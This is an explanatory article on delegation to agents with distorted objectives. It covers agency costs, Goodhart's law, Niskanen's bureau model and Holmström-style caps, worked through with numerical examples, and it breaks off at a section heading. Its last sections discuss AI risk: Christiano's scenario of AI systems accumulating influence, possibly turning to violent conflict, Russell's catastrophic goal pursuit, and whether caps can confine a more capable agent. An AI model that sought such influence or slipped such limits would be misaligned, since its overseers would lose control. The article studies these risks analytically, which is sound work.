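# Delegation to an Agent with a Distorted Objective: Overconsumption, Overwork and Goodhart's Law

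## How a difference in aims between delegator and delegate leads to excess

Delegation means giving someone else a task and some of the decisions it involves. Economists call the party who delegates the principal and the party who receives the task the agent. A chief executive is an agent for shareholders, a surgeon for a patient, a contractor for a ministry, and booking software for a traveler. The two parties seldom want exactly the same thing. If the agent cares more than the principal about the benefits of an activity, or less about its costs, the agent will do more of it than the principal would have chosen, for example by buying too much, building too big or working too long.

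Adam Smith warned in 1776 that "negligence and profusion" would prevail in joint-stock companies, because their directors manage other people's money. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) opens with that passage and gave the subject much of its modern vocabulary. It describes agency as a contract in which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to decide. As long as both pursue their own interests, the agent will sometimes choose against the principal's, and preventing this costs money. The principal spends on monitoring, the agent may spend on guarantees of good conduct, and some divergence usually remains. Jensen and Meckling call the money value of this divergence the residual loss. It is also called agency loss, the value the principal loses because the agent's choice differs from the one the principal would have made. They saw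 the problem at every level of firms, and in universities, cooperatives, government bureaus and unions.

The agent need not be a person. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, apply the term to any entity that one can usefully describe as pursuing goals, including companies, governments and AI systems. They also explain why the principal cannot simply dictate everything the agent does. An agent is useful because it has skills, knowledge or time that the principal lacks, and it can use them only if the principal leaves some choices open to it. This set of choices is the agent's discretion, and it also lets an agent with different aims do harm.

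A utility function assigns each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the party prefers. The principal's true objective is the ranking by which the principal judges outcomes, even if that ranking is foolish or selfish. The distorted objective is what the agent maximizes when it weighs benefits or costs differently from the principal. Overconsumption means using more of a good or resource than is best under the true objective, and overwork means putting in more effort than is best under that objective, counting the cost of effort. Both are defined relative to the true objective, so a sixty-hour week is not overwork if the principal would choose sixty hours after taking exhaustion into account.

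### Where the distortion enters

Sometimes an agent goes to excess because it wants something different from what the delegator wants. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a firm expanding into a new market. The local manager knows conditions there better than headquarters does, but running a larger business can bring higher pay and a better chance of promotion. The manager therefore favors larger investments than headquarters would, even if the manager understands the market perfectly.

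In other cases the problem is the measure. A principal that cannot observe what it cares about will often reward a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as a sales figure, a test score or, in machine learning, a reward learned from human ratings. A waiter who depends on tips, for example, has a reason to pour very large glasses of wine, even without any fondness for pouring. Large glasses please the guests, who then tip more, but the tips don't reflect what the wine costs the restaurant.

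Goodhart's law, the usual name for trouble with proxies, comes from British monetary policy. Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped to estimate how much money the public would want to hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it to argue that interest rates could control money growth without direct limits on lending. The limits ended in 1971, and within a couple of years the relationship for broad money had broken down. In *Whither Now?* (1997), Goodhart blamed much of this on the reform itself, which had led banks to compete for deposits by offering far more attractive interest rates. Similar relationships were failing in other countries, almost always worst for the monetary measure that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. In a joking footnote to *Problems of Monetary Management*, written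 for a 1975 conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia and reprinted in 1984, Goodhart said that a statistical regularity collapses once a government relies on it for control. The best-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), which is about the auditing of British universities.

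An agent can also share the principal's aims, be judged by a sound measure and still go too far because it misjudges the facts. A developer who overestimates future rents builds too high, even for an owner with identical goals. *Confidence and Organizations* (2026) examines one such misjudgment, in which the agent trusts its own information too much or too little. A principal may benefit from delegating to an extremely overconfident agent, but never to an extremely underconfident one whose decisions are biased on average, since the agent's private information is the only reason to accept the bias and an extremely underconfident agent makes little use of it.

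An observer who sees only an agent's choices may be unable to tell whether they result from its tastes, its measures or its misjudgments. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for an agent that must gather costly information before it picks from a list of options. Misaligned beliefs, misaligned preferences and payments attached to particular actions can all produce the same pattern of choices. The cause matters when someone tries to correct the agent, because accurate figures will make an agent that had underestimated the costs cut back but will not change what an empire builder does if it already knew the figures.

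Korinek and Balwit sort the failures by stage instead. The principal may fail to identify its own goal, the principal may convey the goal badly, or the agent may translate it into the wrong actions. A poor proxy is a failure to convey the goal. A failure to identify the goal is more awkward because it leaves no settled true objective against which to measure the agent's error.

### A worked example

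Some invented figures show how a difference in weights becomes an excess in quantity. A principal needs x units of something, say advertising. Each unit brings a benefit of 10. The cost of x units is x²/2, so each further unit costs more than the one before. The principal's utility is

U(x) = 10x − x²/2.

Another unit is worth buying as long as its benefit, 10, exceeds its marginal cost, x. The two are equal at x = 10, where the principal's net benefit is 100 − 50 = 50.

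If an agent makes the decision and overvalues the benefit by 20%, it maximizes 12x − x²/2 and picks 12 units. Their net value to the principal is 120 − 72 = 48, which is 2 less than the maximum of 50. An agent that values the benefit at twice its true level picks 20 units, whose benefit and cost are both 200, so the principal gains nothing. At 2.5 times the true level, the agent picks 25 units. These bring in 250 and cost 312.5, leaving the principal 62.5 worse off than with no advertising.

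| Agent's weight on the benefit (true weight = 1) | Units chosen | Value to the principal | Agency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 48 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| 2.5 | 25 | −62.5 | 112.5 |

An agent that undervalues the benefit also harms the principal, and buying five units too few does exactly as much harm as buying five too many. But the loss from buying too little can't exceed 50, which is what the principal forgoes if the agent sees no benefit and buys nothing. The loss from buying too much is limited only by the money available.

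Suppose instead that the agent values the benefit correctly but perceives only half of the cost, so it maximizes 10x − x²/4. Another unit then seems to cost x/2, which reaches 10 at x = 20, the same quantity that the agent with the doubled benefit chose. The two agents match because 20x − x²/2 is twice 10x − x²/4, and doubling every score leaves the order of the options unchanged. Multiplying the benefit by some factor always leads to the same choice as dividing the cost by it, and an agent that exaggerates both by the same factor chooses correctly. The choice depends on how much weight the agent gives the benefit relative to the cost. Someone who spends another person's budget can therefore judge the benefits accurately and still buy twice the right amount.

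The same figures illustrate a Goodhart effect if the score of the agent with the doubled benefit, 20x − x²/2, is used as a proxy for the principal's utility. Between 0 and 10 units, the proxy and the true objective rise together. Between 10 and 20 units, the proxy rises from 150 to 200 while the true value falls from 50 to 0, so raising the proxy makes the principal worse off. How far the agent goes past 10 units depends on optimization pressure, meaning how hard and how widely it searches for options that score well. An agent that considered only options up to 10 units would choose 10, the best amount for the principal, despite its distorted objective. *Robust Delegation*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accordingly treats Goodhart's law as something that amplifies an error in the stated goal, and distinguishes four forms of it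 that tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization.

### Why small distortions cost little and large ones a great deal

In the example a 20% distortion cost the principal only 4% of the value. The reason is general. At the best choice the benefit of the last unit just matches its cost, so a small step in either direction changes almost nothing. If x* is the best choice and the agent misses it by e, then

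U(x* + e) ≈ U(x*) + U′(x*)e + ½U″(x*)e².

The middle term vanishes because the slope U′ is zero at a peak. The loss is therefore about ½|U″(x*)|e², so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. In the advertising example, U″ is −1 and the formula is exact, so an error of 2 causes a loss of 2 and an error of 10 causes a loss of 50.

The rule holds only if the principal's utility is smooth around its maximum. If the principal pays a heavy penalty on the first dollar over budget, utility drops sharply at the limit, and a tiny excess reduces it nearly as much as a large one.

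How much distortion counts as small depends on how steeply costs rise. When the benefit grows in proportion to the quantity and the cost with its square, as above, an agent that counts the benefit at double its true value always wipes out the net value, whatever the other figures. If the cost grew with the cube of the quantity, the agent would have to count the benefit at triple its true value to wipe out the net value. If the cost grew only with the power 1.1, overvaluing the benefit by 10% would be enough, because rising costs would do little to stop the agent from buying more.

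Doing nothing is also a weak comparison, because the principal could usually make the decision itself, with poorer information. He, Li and colleagues compare delegating with deciding alone in a model of headquarters and its manager. The right investment lies somewhere between 0 and 1, depending on market conditions that only the manager sees, and the manager always wants to invest more than that by a fixed amount b. Headquarters loses the square of the gap between the investment made and the right one. If it gives the manager full freedom, it loses up to b², which is 0.01 when b is 0.1 and 0.16 when b is 0.4. If it ignores the manager and fixes the investment at the midpoint, it misses by at most ½ and loses at most 0.25. Headquarters does not know how likely each market condition is, so the model compares worst cases, and by that standard full freedom is better when b is below ½ and worse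 when b is above it. Rules that leave some of the manager's options to chance do better than either. Foerster and Habermacher summarize a related result by Dessein from 2002, in which the alternative to delegating is to ask the agent for advice. A decision-maker often delegates because advice from an agent with different aims conveys only part of what the agent knows, but may keep authority when the aims differ considerably.

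The advertising example leaves out one benefit of delegation, because its agent is no better at the job than the principal. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) weigh an agent's misalignment against the accuracy of its beliefs and its reach, meaning the actions available to it. They prove that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if alignment is close to perfect, but that delegating one particular kind of decision can make sense despite significant misalignment. For example, people sensibly hire financial advisers whose fees they would rather not pay. Even a small advantage in skill can justify delegation. If the agent's expertise raised the true benefit of each unit of advertising from 10 to 11, and the agent still overvalued that benefit by 20%, it would buy 13.2 units and leave the principal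 with about 58, compared with at most 50 if the principal acted alone.

These comparisons all assume that the principal knows roughly how distorted the agent is. With AI systems, people tend to underestimate the distortion. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) reports an experiment in which subjects made choices about risk, delayed rewards, generosity and strategic games, then predicted what OpenAI's GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user, with a bonus for accuracy. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what the model chose. Subjects also expected the model to choose much as they had, and those with more experience of such systems predicted no better. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may match people's expectations more closely, but the habit of projecting one's own tastes does not depend on which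 model is in use. Under the square rule, a user with average tastes in the paper's model who anticipates half of the system's bias anticipates only a quarter of the loss, and so may delegate decisions that it would have been better to keep.

### Too much consumption and too much work at once

Work is often what pays for consumption, and then a single distortion can inflate both. In another invented case, a client asks a financial planner to set the length of the client's working day. Each hour of work pays for one unit of consumption, so consumption c equals hours h. The client's utility is

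U = 64 ln(c) − h²/2,

where the logarithm makes each further unit of consumption worth less than the last, and the second term makes each further hour more tiring. One more hour brings the client about 64/h and costs about h. The two are equal at 8 hours.

The planner cares more about consumption than the client does and replaces the client's 64 with 100. It therefore chooses 10 hours, where 100/h equals h. The client works 10 hours and consumes 10 units, when 8 of each would have been best. The planner overvalues only consumption, but the budget requires more work to pay for it. The two extra units are worth about 14.3 to the client, but the two extra hours reduce the client's welfare by 18, for a net loss of about 3.7. The planner values the same two units at 22.3, so it judges the longer day worthwhile.

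The planner's weight on consumption is 56% too high, but hours rise by only 25% because each additional unit of consumption adds less value than the last, even on the planner's inflated scale. The square rule again gives a fair estimate of the loss, predicting 4. As with advertising, underestimating the drawbacks can produce the same excess as overestimating the benefits. A planner that used the correct weight of 64 but counted only 64% of the client's fatigue would also choose 10 hours.

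Overconsumption can occur without overwork when something other than work can pay for consumption. A planner with access to the client's credit could raise spending this year without increasing the client's hours until the debts fell due. A delegate can also err toward too little work. Employers have traditionally worried about this because an employee feels all of the fatigue and receives only part of the proceeds. The planner is in the opposite position because it sets hours that somebody else will work.

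## The agency-economics view: a limited loss that pay and caps can reduce

Shareholders hire managers even though they know that managers have their own interests. Economists who study agency start from this fact and treat the difference in aims as a cost of getting help, much like a wage. The principal can reduce the loss by tying the agent's pay to results, inspecting its work, forbidding some choices or hiring someone else. Each remedy costs something, so a sensible principal stops before the loss reaches zero. The principal can also decline to delegate if it expects to do better alone, which limits the loss as long as the principal can foresee it.

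### Perquisites and who pays for them

Jensen and Meckling study an entrepreneur who owns an entire firm, sells part of it to outside investors and continues to run it. They examine spending on perquisites, the benefits a manager takes from the firm in forms other than pay, such as a lavish office, an unnecessarily large computer or purchases from friends. A sole owner who spends a dollar of the firm's money on perquisites loses a dollar. An owner who has kept 95% of the shares loses only 95 cents, and so keeps spending until the last dollar brings just 95 cents' worth of enjoyment. The manager overconsumes because he doesn't count the 5 cents of each dollar that the outside investors lose.

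Suppose that the first dollar of perquisites is worth $2 to the manager and that the value of each further dollar falls steadily, reaching $1 at a total of $100,000 and zero at $200,000. A sole owner would stop at $100,000. After selling half of the shares, the manager bears half of the cost and stops at $150,000. The extra $50,000 reduces the value of the firm, and Jensen and Meckling count it as the residual loss. Since the manager gets $37,500 of enjoyment from it, the net waste is $12,500. A manager who had sold 5% of the shares would overspend by $5,000, a tenth as much, and waste $125, a hundredth as much, as the square rule implies.

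Jensen and Meckling prove that the entrepreneur bears the whole loss whenever investors correctly predict how the entrepreneur will behave as manager. If the firm would be worth $1 million with perquisites at $100,000, investors who expect them to stay at that level would pay $500,000 for half of it. Investors who foresee the extra spending value the firm at $950,000 and pay $475,000. The entrepreneur then has $475,000 in cash and a half share worth the same amount, which is $50,000 less in total than the firm would have been worth without the extra spending.

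An entrepreneur who will bear the loss has a reason to accept supervision. Suppose a $5,000 audit would hold perquisites at $110,000. The firm would then be worth $985,000, $35,000 more than without the audit, and the entrepreneur would give up perquisites worth $28,000. The entrepreneur would come out $7,000 ahead and should agree to the audit before selling the shares. It makes no difference whether the investors pay for the audit, which Jensen and Meckling call monitoring, or the entrepreneur does, which they call bonding, because the share price adjusts.

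The audit leaves $10,000 of excess spending in place. Stopping it would save the firm $10,000 but deprive the manager of enjoyment worth $9,500, so nobody should pay more than $500 to prevent it. Jensen and Meckling therefore object to calling an agency relationship inefficient merely because some loss remains, which they compare to calling the world inefficient because iron ore isn't free.

The remaining loss also depends on how easily the owners can replace the manager or sell the firm to someone who would run it better. Competition for customers helps less than one might expect, because if every rival has agency costs at least as high, none can use lower costs to drive the firm out of business.

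### Effort, empire building and pay

Jensen and Meckling thought perquisites were probably a smaller problem than lack of effort, the opposite of overwork. They expected a manager with a shrinking stake to do too little to find profitable new ventures. In their model, the firm also stays smaller than it would if outsiders could control the manager at no cost, because each round of outside money brings agency costs. Empire building, or expansion beyond what profits the owners, requires a manager who gains from size itself, like the local manager in He, Li and colleagues' example.

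The advertising example can be adapted to show how ownership restrains such a manager. Let the firm's profit from a division of size x be 10x − x²/2, which is highest at 10 units. The manager owns a share s of the firm and gets private satisfaction worth 1 from every unit of size, and so maximizes

s(10x − x²/2) + x.

A manager who owns a share s of the firm builds 10 + 1/s units. With half of the shares, the manager builds 12 units and the firm loses 2 of its possible profit of 50. With a tenth of the shares, the manager builds 20 units and the firm makes no profit. Paying managers partly in stock therefore reduces empire building, though the other owners have to give up that stock. Pay tied to a narrower measure, such as sales, can draw effort away from whatever the measure omits. Jensen and Meckling did not work out the case of the very large corporation whose managers own little or no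 stock. In this example, the distortion grows without limit as the manager's share approaches zero.

An entrepreneur could keep all the shares by borrowing instead of selling some, but debt distorts decisions too. As Jensen and Meckling point out, nobody lends $100 million to a firm whose owner has put in $10,000. Such an owner would have a strong incentive to gamble, because the lenders would bear most of the losses while the owner kept most of the gains.

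### The bureau that maximizes its budget

In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, Niskanen (1968) assumed that the head of a government bureau, who owns no shares in it, tries to obtain the largest possible budget, because salary, power, reputation, patronage and ease of management all tend to grow with it. He thought this would hold even for officials with little interest in money, since a reformer needs a budget too. He also assumed that a bureau offers the legislature an entire program for an entire budget, rather than selling its services by the unit. It can therefore demand as much as the program is worth, like a monopolist making a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

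The model is easiest to follow in the notation of Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*. The legislature values Q units of output at aQ − bQ², so each further unit is worth less than the last. Let every unit cost c. Efficient output is the quantity at which the value of one more unit, a − 2bQ, equals its cost:

Q = (a − c)/2b.

The bureau's budget equals the full value of its output. The bureau wants the budget to be as large as possible, but it has to be able to deliver what it promises, so the budget must at least cover the cost:

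aQ − bQ² ≥ cQ.

Dividing by Q gives a − bQ ≥ c, and the largest output that satisfies this is

Q = (a − c)/b,

which is exactly twice the efficient output. The surplus, meaning the value of the output minus its cost, would have been (a − c)²/4b at the efficient level. At twice that level it is zero, because the second half of the output costs more than it is worth by just as much as the first half is worth more than it costs.

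With a = 100, b = 1 and c = 60, the efficient output is 20 units, which are worth 1,600 and cost 1,200. The bureau produces 40 units, which are worth 2,400 and cost 2,400. It produces too many units but makes each one as cheaply as possible, so an auditor would find no idle staff or padded invoices.

The doubling occurs only if the need to cover costs limits the bureau's output, which in this example requires a unit cost of at least 50. At a unit cost of 30, the efficient output is 35 units. The value of the program peaks at 50 units, so a bureau that wants the largest budget stops there, collects 2,500 and needs only 1,500 to do the work. It can waste the other 1,000 on unnecessary staff or easier working conditions. The legislature again gains nothing on balance, but it never pays more than the output is worth, so it ends up as well off as it would be with no program. The agent in the advertising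 example could leave its principal worse off than that.

In Niskanen's example, where costs rise with output, a competitive industry would produce 100 units and leave consumers a surplus of 5,000, while a bureau would produce about 167 units and leave them none. But the suppliers of labor and materials would gain about 3,472 from the bureau, compared with 1,250 from the competitive industry, so Niskanen expected them to support the bureau politically.

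*The Synergy of Practice and Theory* (Weimer, 2013) recounts that Niskanen was troubled by the most common case in his model, in which bureaus produced too much but wasted nothing. In 1975 he instead assumed that bureaucrats want income and perquisites rather than a larger total budget. Both depend on output and on the gap between the budget and the lowest possible cost. A private manager typically receives part of that gap as profit. Civil service rules forbid this, so the bureaucrat takes it in perquisites and an easier job, and hides the true cost from the legislature to protect the next budget.

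Miller and Moe mainly criticize how the model treats the legislature, which reveals the most it would pay for every level of output and then lets the bureau choose. They keep the budget-maximizing bureaucrat, but in their version a legislative committee pays a fixed price per unit and decides how many units to buy. If the committee reveals in advance how much it would buy at each price, the bureau picks the price that brings in the most money. If the committee hides this and makes the bureau state its costs first, the bureau does best by reporting its true average cost, since a higher figure could lose it business. The table applies their formulas to the figures above.

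| Procedure | Output at unit cost 60 | Legislature's net benefit | Output at unit cost 30 | Legislature's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau makes an all-or-nothing offer (Niskanen) | 40 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Committee buys by the unit and reveals its demand | 20 | 400 | 25 | 625 |
| Committee buys by the unit and hides its demand | 20 | 400 | 35 | 1,225 |

A committee that hides its demand gets the efficient output at either unit cost. If it reveals its demand when the unit cost is 30, it gets too little, because a bureau that only wants a bigger budget does best by charging 50 a unit and selling 25. Contracting the work out, as many of Niskanen's followers recommended, does not reliably help. In this example, a private monopolist that knew the committee's demand would supply only half of the efficient amount. Miller and Moe conclude that the legislature deserves much of the blame for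 oversized government, because it decides how to bargain.

### What officials want and what the tests found

Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, doubted that senior officials want large budgets. Much of a ministry's budget passes straight through to contractors, local bodies and benefit recipients, and does little for the officials in charge. Those who campaign for a bigger budget also have to put in the effort themselves, while the whole bureau shares the rewards. In a 1991 book, Dunleavy proposed that senior officials instead reshape their bureaus, giving up routine work, staff and money to run a small, prestigious office that advises ministers rather than a large one that processes claims. On this account, the agent's objective is still distorted, but the agent overconsumes interesting work instead of money.

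Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, compared Dunleavy's bureau-shaping theory with the Next Steps reforms, which from 1988 moved executive work out of British ministries and into separate agencies. They interviewed 77 serving and retired senior officials from four departments. They found that politicians had done more than civil servants to create the agencies. Some officials enjoyed management, and many saw no clear line between managing and advising. The reforms had also given senior officials more management work, whereas the theory predicted less. Marsh and colleagues still judged bureau-shaping a significant advance on budget maximization. Interviews may reflect how officials like to remember their decisions, but Dunleavy relied on budget data and had to infer officials' motives.

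Direct tests have not supported Niskanen's model. In the model, a cheaper service leads to a larger budget. When the unit cost in the example falls from 60 to 55, output rises from 40 to 45 and spending rises from 2,400 to 2,475. Demand for public services should therefore look elastic, meaning that quantity changes by a larger percentage than price. In *Budget-Maximizing Governmental Agencies*, McGuire (1981) checked this prediction and another about the demand for public employees against existing research, and found support for neither. Weimer calls the overall record mixed and notes that any test must make an assumption about how closely the legislature supervises the bureau.

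Bowling, Cho and Wright (2004), in *Establishing a continuum from minimizing to maximizing bureaucrats*, used surveys of American state agency heads from 1964 to 1998 to question the blanket description of bureaucrats as budget maximizers. Arapis and Bowling (2020), in *From Maximizing to Minimizing*, analyzed about 9,500 responses from such surveys and found a notable number of administrators who wanted no expansion of either their agency's budget or the state's. What administrators tell researchers may differ from what they request from a legislature, but their answers still count against a theory in which every bureau head has the same ambition. Niskanen came to accept that some bureaucrats are zealots for a cause, and according to Weimer he said he had been a zealot for efficiency. Dunleavy (2019), in *The bureaucracy as an interest group*, also faults the early models for assuming woefully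 uninformed legislatures and ministers.

Better evidence of overspending comes from a budget rule that could tempt almost any official. Many agencies lose whatever they have not spent by the end of the fiscal year. Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, found that US federal procurement spending in the last week of the year was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. Information technology projects bought at year-end also had substantially lower quality ratings. The 2013 version of the paper reports that one federal agency, which could carry unspent technology funds into the next year, showed neither the rush of spending nor the drop in quality. That agency may be unusual in other ways, but the contrast fits the economists' claim that changing the rules can reduce waste without changing what officials want. In the model Liebman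 and Mahoney fitted to the data, letting agencies carry funds over raised welfare by up to 13%.

### Delegation by limits alone

A principal that cannot adjust the agent's pay can still restrict its choices. In 1977, Bengt Holmström studied the problem in which this is the principal's only tool. The principal announces a set of permitted decisions, called the delegation set, and the better-informed agent chooses from it. *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2024) describes the standard case. It matches the model of headquarters and its manager, with a right decision θ between 0 and 1, a fixed bias and a squared loss, except that the principal knows that every value of θ is equally likely. Holmström proved that the best delegation set in this case is an interval, and if the agent wants too much, the principal only needs to impose a cap.

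Suppose the agent wants 0.2 more than is right. If it chooses freely, it always overshoots by 0.2, so the loss, measured as squared error, is 0.2² = 0.040. If the principal decides alone, its best choice is the midpoint, ½, and the average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. Even unrestricted delegation is therefore better than none.

Now add a cap k. The agent runs into it whenever θ + 0.2 exceeds k, that is, whenever θ lies between k − 0.2 and 1. In all of those cases the decision is k. A single decision that has to serve a range of equally likely values does best at the middle of the range, so the best cap satisfies

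k = ½[(k − 0.2) + 1],

which gives k = 0.8. For values of θ up to 0.6 the agent still overshoots by 0.2, which contributes 0.6 × 0.04 = 0.024 to the expected loss. For values between 0.6 and 1 the decision is 0.8, which is at most 0.2 away from the right one, and the average of those squared errors adds about 0.005. The expected loss is about 0.029, or 27% less than with free choice.

The cap rules out the right decision whenever θ is above 0.8, but the principal never does worse than without the cap. Even at θ = 1, the capped decision of 0.8 is 0.2 too low, while the agent's free choice would have been 0.2 too high. A looser cap of 1, which rules out only decisions that could never be right, would achieve exactly half the saving.

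If an agent wants an amount that is b above the right level, and b is at most ½, the same steps give a cap of 1 − b and an expected loss of b² − 4b³/3.

| Agent's bias b | Best cap | Loss with free choice | Loss with the best cap | Loss without delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.083 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.083 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.090 | 0.054 | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.160 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
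| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

Without a cap, delegating is worse than deciding alone once the bias exceeds about 0.29. The best cap keeps delegating worthwhile up to a bias of ½, where the cap is so tight that the agent always picks the midpoint. A well-chosen cap therefore limits the loss to what the principal would lose by deciding alone, however biased the agent is. To choose that cap, the principal needs to know the bias and how likely each value of θ is.

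A cap is not always the best restriction. If high values of θ are much rarer than low ones, the principal may gain by also banning some decisions in the middle. An agent that would have picked one of them must then choose a lower or higher decision. When low values are common enough, most such agents choose a lower one, which is closer to what the principal wants. For a constant bias, Ball and Gao give the condition that makes a plain interval best, which is roughly that the likelihood of θ must not fall too quickly as θ rises, though it may fall faster when the bias is smaller. Their own paper studies an agent that must first work to learn θ. The principal may then ban the decision the agent would make without knowing θ, to give it a reason to investigate, and under some conditions prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one.

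### Floors and caps for several goods

Galperti (2015), in *Delegating Resource Allocation*, considers a society that lets its government divide a fixed sum between private consumption and several public services. The government knows more than society does about what each service is worth. It agrees with society about how to divide money among the services but gives too little weight to private consumption, so it overspends on services as a whole. The same model applies to a worker who divides time between several tasks and surfing the internet.

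The direct remedy is a floor under private consumption, which amounts to a cap on total public spending. Galperti shows that such a floor, if it binds in some circumstances, improves on full discretion without distorting how spending is divided among services. A mild cap on one service also improves on full discretion, even though the government will move some of the money this frees into other services and so distort a division on which everyone agreed.

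To see why, suppose that society values private consumption and each of two services by the logarithm of the amount spent, and that the government gives private consumption half of its proper weight. Out of 100, the government spends 20 on private consumption and 40 on each service, while society would want a third spent on each. A cap of 38 on one service frees 2 units, of which the government puts about 0.67 into private consumption and 1.33 into the other service. Society gains overall, because private consumption was far too low and the services were correctly balanced, so by the square rule a small departure from that balance does little harm. A floor of 20.67 under private consumption would have raised it by the same amount without unbalancing the services, and society would have gained slightly more.

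Galperti finds that a principal should add separate caps to the cap on total spending only when the agent's bias is weak. A weakly biased government needs only a loose cap on the total. In a year when one service is exceptionally valuable and the rest are not, the government can overspend on that service while staying under the total cap, and a separate cap on the service limits this. A strongly biased government always spends up to the total cap, so a separate cap would not raise private consumption and would only distort the division among services. If the bias is strong enough, society should fix total spending in advance and leave the division entirely to the government. An organization with many detailed spending rules may therefore trust its agents more than one with a single hard cap does. Galperti's results cover only floors and caps, which are simple to enforce but may not be the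 best possible rules.

### Whether agency models apply to AI

Economists' confidence that agency losses are limited led to a dispute about advanced AI. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had described a future in which people hand more and more decisions to AI systems that pursue proxies for what people want, and some systems come to seek influence for its own sake. The economist Robin Hanson read this as a prediction that more capable agents would extract ever larger rents, meaning gains beyond the minimum needed to get the work done, until people ended up worse off than before. He replied that economists had studied agency failures at length and that their models gave strong evidence against rents that large.

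Christiano answered that his scenario needs only ordinary-sized rents. The main harm comes later, when AI systems have used those rents to build up more influence over the future than people have. People might still be richer than before but control a shrinking share of what happens, and in the worst case the systems would turn to violent conflict. An employee who saves part of an ordinary salary, buys a gun and shoots the employer has done enormous harm that a calculation of agency rents leaves out.

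In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson reviewed the economic literature and concluded that it neither contradicts Christiano's scenario nor reveals much about it. The size of the rents still matters, because a system that earned none would have few resources for building influence. Economic models link higher rents to complex tasks and poor monitoring, both of which may become more common as AI systems improve. Competition lowers rents, and AI systems could face more of it because copying one is much easier than training another human expert. With enough competition for the work, agents may earn no rents even when their aims differ from the principal's and nobody can monitor them closely.

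The models are less informative about another kind of disaster, in which an AI system reaches its goal in a catastrophic way that its designers never considered. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a machine that cures ocean acidification with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Nearly all agency models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and is unsure only which is best or which the agent will take. That assumption rules out Russell's disaster, so the modest losses in these models are no evidence that such a disaster is unlikely. Carlier and Davidson doubted that economists could fix this by adding actions that the principal overlooks, since the bad outcome would follow almost immediately from adding them. One objection is that the conclusions of supply and demand models follow just as directly, and those models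 are still useful. Ordinary employers also overlook possible actions, and if that explained a large part of real agency problems, economists would have had good reason to model it.

Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Economists more often study the reverse, such as a firm that profits from its customers' mistakes. Small changes in the assumptions also change the results a great deal, so even a sound model of managers may be a poor guide to AI systems.

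The models also usually assume that a court will enforce any contract the parties sign. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, objected to Hanson's argument, arguing that human institutions might be unable to hold advanced AI to its agreements. Carlier and Davidson thought the assumption was reasonable if the AI systems were about as capable as people, or if other powerful AI systems enforced the contracts. They added that people would stop using systems they could not hold to a contract, but this assumes people would notice in time and still be able to stop.

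Holmström's approach seems to fit AI better, because it involves no wages and only limits what the agent may do. But it assumes that the limits hold. The cap of 0.8 reduces the principal's loss by 27% because the agent in the model cannot choose 0.81, and the model does not address whether a principal could confine an agent more capable than itself.

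## The Goodhart view: optimizing a flawed objective sacrifices what it leaves out

The Goodhart view starts with a flawed objective, whereas agency economists mostly study an agent that wants something its principal does not, such as a grander office or a larger bureau. Time, money and attention are limited, so an agent that puts more into one thing has less for another. If the objective omits or underweights something the principal values, the agent can raise its score by diverting resources from that thing. The harder the agent searches, the more ways it finds to do this. A hospital manager told only to shorten the waiting list can rush consultations, even with no wish to harm patients or run a bigger hospital.

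A spending cap is less reassuring on this view, because the principal may not know what the agent will neglect. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues for a strong version of the view, in which nobody can tell in advance when further optimizing a general-purpose AI system will become harmful, so its developers need a principled limit on how far they optimize.

### Why objectives leave things out

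Some of what a principal cares about isn't known when the agent has to be judged. Journal editors want to know whether a finding will replicate, but they must accept or reject the paper long before anyone has tried to repeat the study. A university that hires by publication record therefore can't take replication into account either. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) gives this example and adds that measurement takes resources, which limits how many questions a test can have and how many reviewers can read a paper.

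Lawyers and economists have long studied the same difficulty in contracts, which can't state what should happen in every situation. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) lists the usual reasons: the parties make mistakes, courts can't enforce some terms, and thinking through every case takes too much effort. Designers of AI systems likewise make errors, care about things that are hard to measure, and have limited engineering budgets.

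Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed this comparison in a 2018 paper, *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. They treat a reward function as an incomplete contract, and emphasize that law and custom fill the gaps in contracts between people. A mover who earns a fee per box knows that the customer also wants the vase in the hallway left intact, although the contract doesn't mention it. A robot rewarded for each box delivered has no such background unless somebody builds it in. Today's language models have absorbed much human custom from text, so they can probably predict that the customer wants the vase intact, but they may not act on that prediction when the reward ignores the vase.

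### Four ways a proxy comes apart from the goal

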